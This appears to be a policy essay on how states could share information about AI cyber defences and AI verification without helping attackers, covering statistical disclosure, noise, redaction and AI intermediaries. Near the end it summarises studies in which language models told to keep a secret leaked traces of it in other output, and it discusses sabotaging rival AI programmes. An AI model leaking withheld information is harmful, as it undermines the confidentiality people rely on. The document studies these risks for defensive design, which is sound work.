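Gaps matter more when a defence consists of many copies of the same system. The 20 interceptors in the example stop almost everything only if they fail independently. If all 20 run the same AI and a certain decoy fools it, the decoy defeats all of them, so a leak of that one fact could remove the advantage of having 20.

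Drexler would probably answer that AI will leave fewer gaps to hide. He expects AI to write software with mathematical proofs that the software works as specified. A state could publish such a proof without helping an attacker much. However, a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and nobody can fully specify a decoy that no one has invented yet. Using several different AI systems would also make shared failures less likely, though inspectors would have more systems to check.

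The transition could be dangerous too. Drexler thinks AI might shorten it to months. If one state had built 80 percent of its shield and its rival only 40 percent, the rival might fear that it would soon be unable to retaliate. Accurate monitoring would confirm that fear. Drexler proposes coordinating the deployments, so the two sides would have to agree on the pace of deployment as well as the end state.

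### Defences built into civilian life

Inspectors who examine an AI defence may also learn about what it defends. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to explain why states have managed to limit some and not others. It considers how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close inspection reveals much besides what they came to check.

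A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspecting it would reveal too much about the rest of the armed forces. States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in this zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. Reactors and bomb programmes can be hard to tell apart, but they are isolated from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the armed forces.

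An AI cyber defence would probably fall into the dead zone, because it would run in hospitals, banks, telephone networks and military bases, and its inspectors could learn how all of them work. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate, and their data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, are only indirect evidence about defensive software.

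The history of rockets is more encouraging, because it shows that states can make a technology easier to recognise by changing how they deploy it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their ballistic missiles and failed, largely because military rockets were still hard to distinguish from civilian ones. By the 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets took off from launch centres above ground, and the two governments agreed on limits. Drexler's constrained weapons would be an attempt to make military technology easier to recognise in the same way. This would be harder for a cyber defence, which has to run on the networks it protects.

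### Why monitoring can lead to demands for more

Better sensors and AI analysis could let states check an agreement with fewer visits. But Jane Vaynman argued in a talk, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, that the information they collect can also reveal other capabilities or targets. People often give away such information without noticing. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) cites presidential bodyguards who exposed the movements of heads of state by recording their runs on a fitness app.

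Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this problem can reinforce itself. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each would need data about the other's chips and how it uses them. These data might also reveal how quickly the other could mobilise its computing power and which of its sites do secret work. The inspected state would therefore restrict the data. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying and would ask for more access, which would make the inspected state more afraid of spying.

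AI can speed up this loop. An AI that is better at spotting violations is also better at drawing other conclusions from the same records. The inspected state must also consider what future systems might extract from records that its rival stores today. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

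Pressure for more access can also have a sound technical basis. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing an inspector could not rule out from a machine's power use alone. In the worst case, the amount was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. With more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work, it fell to as little as 0.059 times. A state that shares only power readings therefore proves very little, but rerunning its work requires giving the code and data to some trusted computer.

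Daley thinks that good design can slow the loop but not stop it. He wants monitoring systems to have "filterability". Such systems would separate the fact an inspector needs from everything else, and let the inspected state check what they had collected, kept and passed on. He mentions a method that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he doesn't think it proves that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state.

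Few proposals measure leakage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 ways to check an agreement and treats loss of privacy as a drawback, but its ranking is an informal judgement. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for verifying the output of commercial AI services, comes closer to what Daley wants because it lists in advance everything that a customer may learn, and it deliberately excludes any running count of requests. If a service numbered its requests, a customer who received number 5,000 on Monday and number 9,000 on Tuesday would know how busy it had been. In the same way, an inspector could learn how many attacks a cyber defence had handled.

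Others are more hopeful. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what large data centres are doing. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. States could start using the last three fairly soon. The technical methods would reveal more, but many have not yet been built or tested. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information. Uppsala University (2026) expects oversight of the most advanced models to remain selective, partly because deep access to systems and training data is hard to justify.

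### Relying on sabotage instead

States that can't verify each other's AI programmes might instead rely on being able to damage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and that this prospect deters such bids. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. Like nuclear deterrence, it depends on each side remaining vulnerable.

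A strong enough defence becomes a threat, which reverses part of Drexler's argument. Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back among the possible "superweapons" that AI might produce. By the same logic, an AI cyber defence that nobody could penetrate would protect its owner's most dangerous AI projects from sabotage. Proof that the defence worked perfectly would therefore alarm rivals, who might be calmer if they saw evidence of its weaknesses.

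But a state can't easily leave its AI programme open to sabotage by a great power while protecting it from everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to guard their models against theft by terrorists and small hostile states, and many measures against theft would also keep out a rival's saboteurs. They also recommend transparency into data centres, which could prevent false alarms but would help an attacker choose targets. Drexler accepts that deterrence has kept the nuclear powers at peace, but considers it fragile because a single failure could be catastrophic. Both approaches face the trade-off between transparency and security, since both require rivals to learn something about each other's AI programmes.

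### What a state could publish about an AI cyber defence

A state might use AI agents to defend its government offices, power stations, banks and hospitals against hackers. Declaring that the agents are only defensive would not be very convincing, since similar agents could attack.

Limits on what the agents can do would be more convincing. The state could declare that they act only on the networks they protect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that might help to check this by recording hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers. The owner would keep the traffic and later supply it to a secure facility, which could analyse it without showing it to the inspectors. The analysis might reveal whether the agents had attacked anyone.

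Declaring the limits would also help attackers. Knowing that the agents would not pursue them onto their own computers, they could retreat and try again. If the agents needed a person's permission to disconnect a power station, attackers would know to expect a slow response there. A rival would still have to worry that copies of the agents were running elsewhere without the limits. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task.

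The state could also publish an average test score, such as the share of simulated attacks that the agents stopped. This would show a rival roughly how strong the defence was without showing an attacker which site to choose, as in the earlier example of two sites.

A rival and an attacker would both learn more from separate scores for each sector. The rival might worry if military networks scored far higher than hospitals, since a government preparing for war might protect its forces first. But the attacker would see that hospitals were easier targets. Statisticians call this problem group disclosure. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) gives the example of matching employment records with tax records. If only 10 percent of the chief executives in the employment records appear in the tax records, readers learn that most chief executives pay no tax, even though nobody has been named.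 If a country had only two nuclear power stations, a score for that sector would reveal almost as much as a score for each station.

A list of unfixed flaws would be too dangerous to publish, but the state could post a hash of each flaw's description and release the details after a repair, as Anthropic does in its Glasswing ledger. Until then, a rival would learn little more than how many flaws the state admitted to. The argument against relying on secrecy, which *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies to AI, is a good reason to let outsiders examine the agents' design but a much weaker reason to publish a flaw that the state can't repair for another six months.

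### How an average can expose one site

Publishing an updated average can reveal an individual site's score, even if the first average was safe to publish. Suppose ten sites have an average score of 0.90, an eleventh joins, and the average falls to 0.86. If the first ten scores haven't changed, anyone can work out the eleventh site's score.

11 × 0.86 − 10 × 0.90 = 9.46 − 9.00 = 0.46

The newcomer stops fewer than half of the simulated attacks, and an attacker could locate it from a news report about its joining. Rounding to two decimal places provides little protection, because an attacker could still work out that the newcomer's score lies between about 0.36 and 0.57, far below the others' average.

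An upgrade can reveal a weak site too. If one of ten sites replaces its system and the average rises from 0.90 to 0.92, that site must have improved by 0.20. No score can exceed 1, so the site scored 0.80 or below before the upgrade. An attacker who noticed a similar site still using the old system would have reason to attack that site.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025), which deals with official statistics, counts a statistic as a clear disclosure if readers can deduce one respondent's answer from it with certainty. A single average isn't a clear disclosure when readers know nothing else, but the pair in the first example comes close to being one. Zero-knowledge methods, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores for AI, wouldn't solve this problem. The state could use them to prove that it had calculated each average correctly without revealing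 the site scores, but readers could still compare the averages.

### Making the figures less precise

The state could publish scores in coarse bands. Rounding to the nearest tenth would turn both averages in the first example into 0.9, and the newcomer could have any score. But 0.9 would cover both a defence that stopped 85 percent of attacks and one that stopped almost 95 percent, even though the second would let through only about a third as many. A rival watching for an impenetrable defence might miss most of the improvement.

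The coarsest way to report a test score is as a pass or a fail. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for auditing computer models used in lending, calculates that each such result leaks at most one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. Ten tests a month would leak at most 120 bits in a year. That can reveal a lot if the rival may choose the pass mark each time. It could ask whether a score is above 0.50, then above 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer, and so on, and know the score to the nearest hundredth after seven answers. The two sides would therefore have to fix the pass mark in advance.

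Delaying publication protects weak sites if the state repairs them in the meantime. If improving the eleventh site takes four months, an average published six months late would lead attackers to a weakness that no longer existed. But a rival that fears a surprise attack needs current information, and in six months the state could have replaced the whole system. Daley similarly argues that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

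Adding random errors, or noise, to the averages hinders an attacker more than a rival. Suppose the state adds an error to each average, typically about 0.02 in either direction. A rival still knows the overall score fairly well. But to find the newcomer's score, an attacker has to multiply one average by 10 and the other by 11, which multiplies the errors too. The typical error in the attacker's answer is about 0.30, so a result of 0.46 could easily come from a site with a true score of 0.76.

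The protection weakens if the state publishes often with a new error each time. With 12 monthly reports from before the newcomer joined and 12 from after, an attacker could average each set and reduce the typical error to about 0.09. The state could prevent this by reusing the same error until the true score changes.

A rival would also have to trust that the errors were random, because a state that wanted to look weaker could subtract 0.05 from its score and blame chance. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows how outsiders could check, without trusting an auditor, that a developer had trained an AI model with differential privacy, a method that uses noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. A similar check on published scores would make noise much more useful for reassuring rivals.

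American AI laws take a simpler approach and let companies redact sensitive passages. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, but lets them remove what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, also allowed redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, but let state officials see a nearly complete version on request.

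These laws are meant to inform the public and American officials, so they would do less to reassure a foreign government. Beijing would see only the redacted text and have to trust an American official's judgement of the rest. Explaining a redaction can also help an attacker. If a company says it removed, for cybersecurity reasons, a passage on detecting intruders, readers may suspect that its detection has a weakness.

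### A go-between that can forget

Another remedy is a trusted third party, like the neutral monitor Coe and Vaynman consider. But a human inspector who has seen a list of weak sites can't forget it, and might later work for an intelligence service. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* adds that two parties who secretly share what they know can often learn more than either was supposed to.

An AI intermediary could be erased after each inspection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for monitoring data centres, includes memory wiping among its protections against leaks. *defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggests using secure AI systems as intermediaries so that groups could share information currently too sensitive to discuss.

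*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how such a go-between could work. Each side commits to its secret data by publishing a hash of it. The hardware then certifies that an agreed AI model produced its answer from exactly that data, and a second model checks whether the answer reveals any secrets. The state could submit its cyber defence's test records, and the AI could report whether the average score fell within an agreed range. The rival would still have to trust the hardware and the model, and would need some assurance that the test records were genuine.

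Sealing data inside a machine doesn't control what the machine's answers reveal. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), which tests controls on AI services that run inside protected hardware, acknowledges that the services' outputs may still reveal more than intended. AI models are also prone to leaking secrets inadvertently. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a secret number and asked for it directly 160 times. The models refused every time, but the researchers could still detect traces of the number in other output.

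*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found a similar problem in stories. One model, told not to reveal the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens above the Atlantic. Guesses between two options, based on the stories of four models, were right 70 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Such hints could add up over many inspections. If each of five reports allowed a guess with a 78 percent chance of being right, and the hints were independent, the majority of the guesses would be right about 93 percent of the time. The models in these tests wrote freely, and some are no longer the most advanced, so a current model filling in a fixed form might leak much less.

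The safest go-between would answer only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for hints. It could confirm that the agents had stayed inside their own networks, which might reassure a rival. A yes-or-no answer is less useful for showing how strong the defence is. If the go-between confirmed only that the average score was below 0.95, the rival would know that the defence wasn't perfect, but not whether its own attacks could get through.
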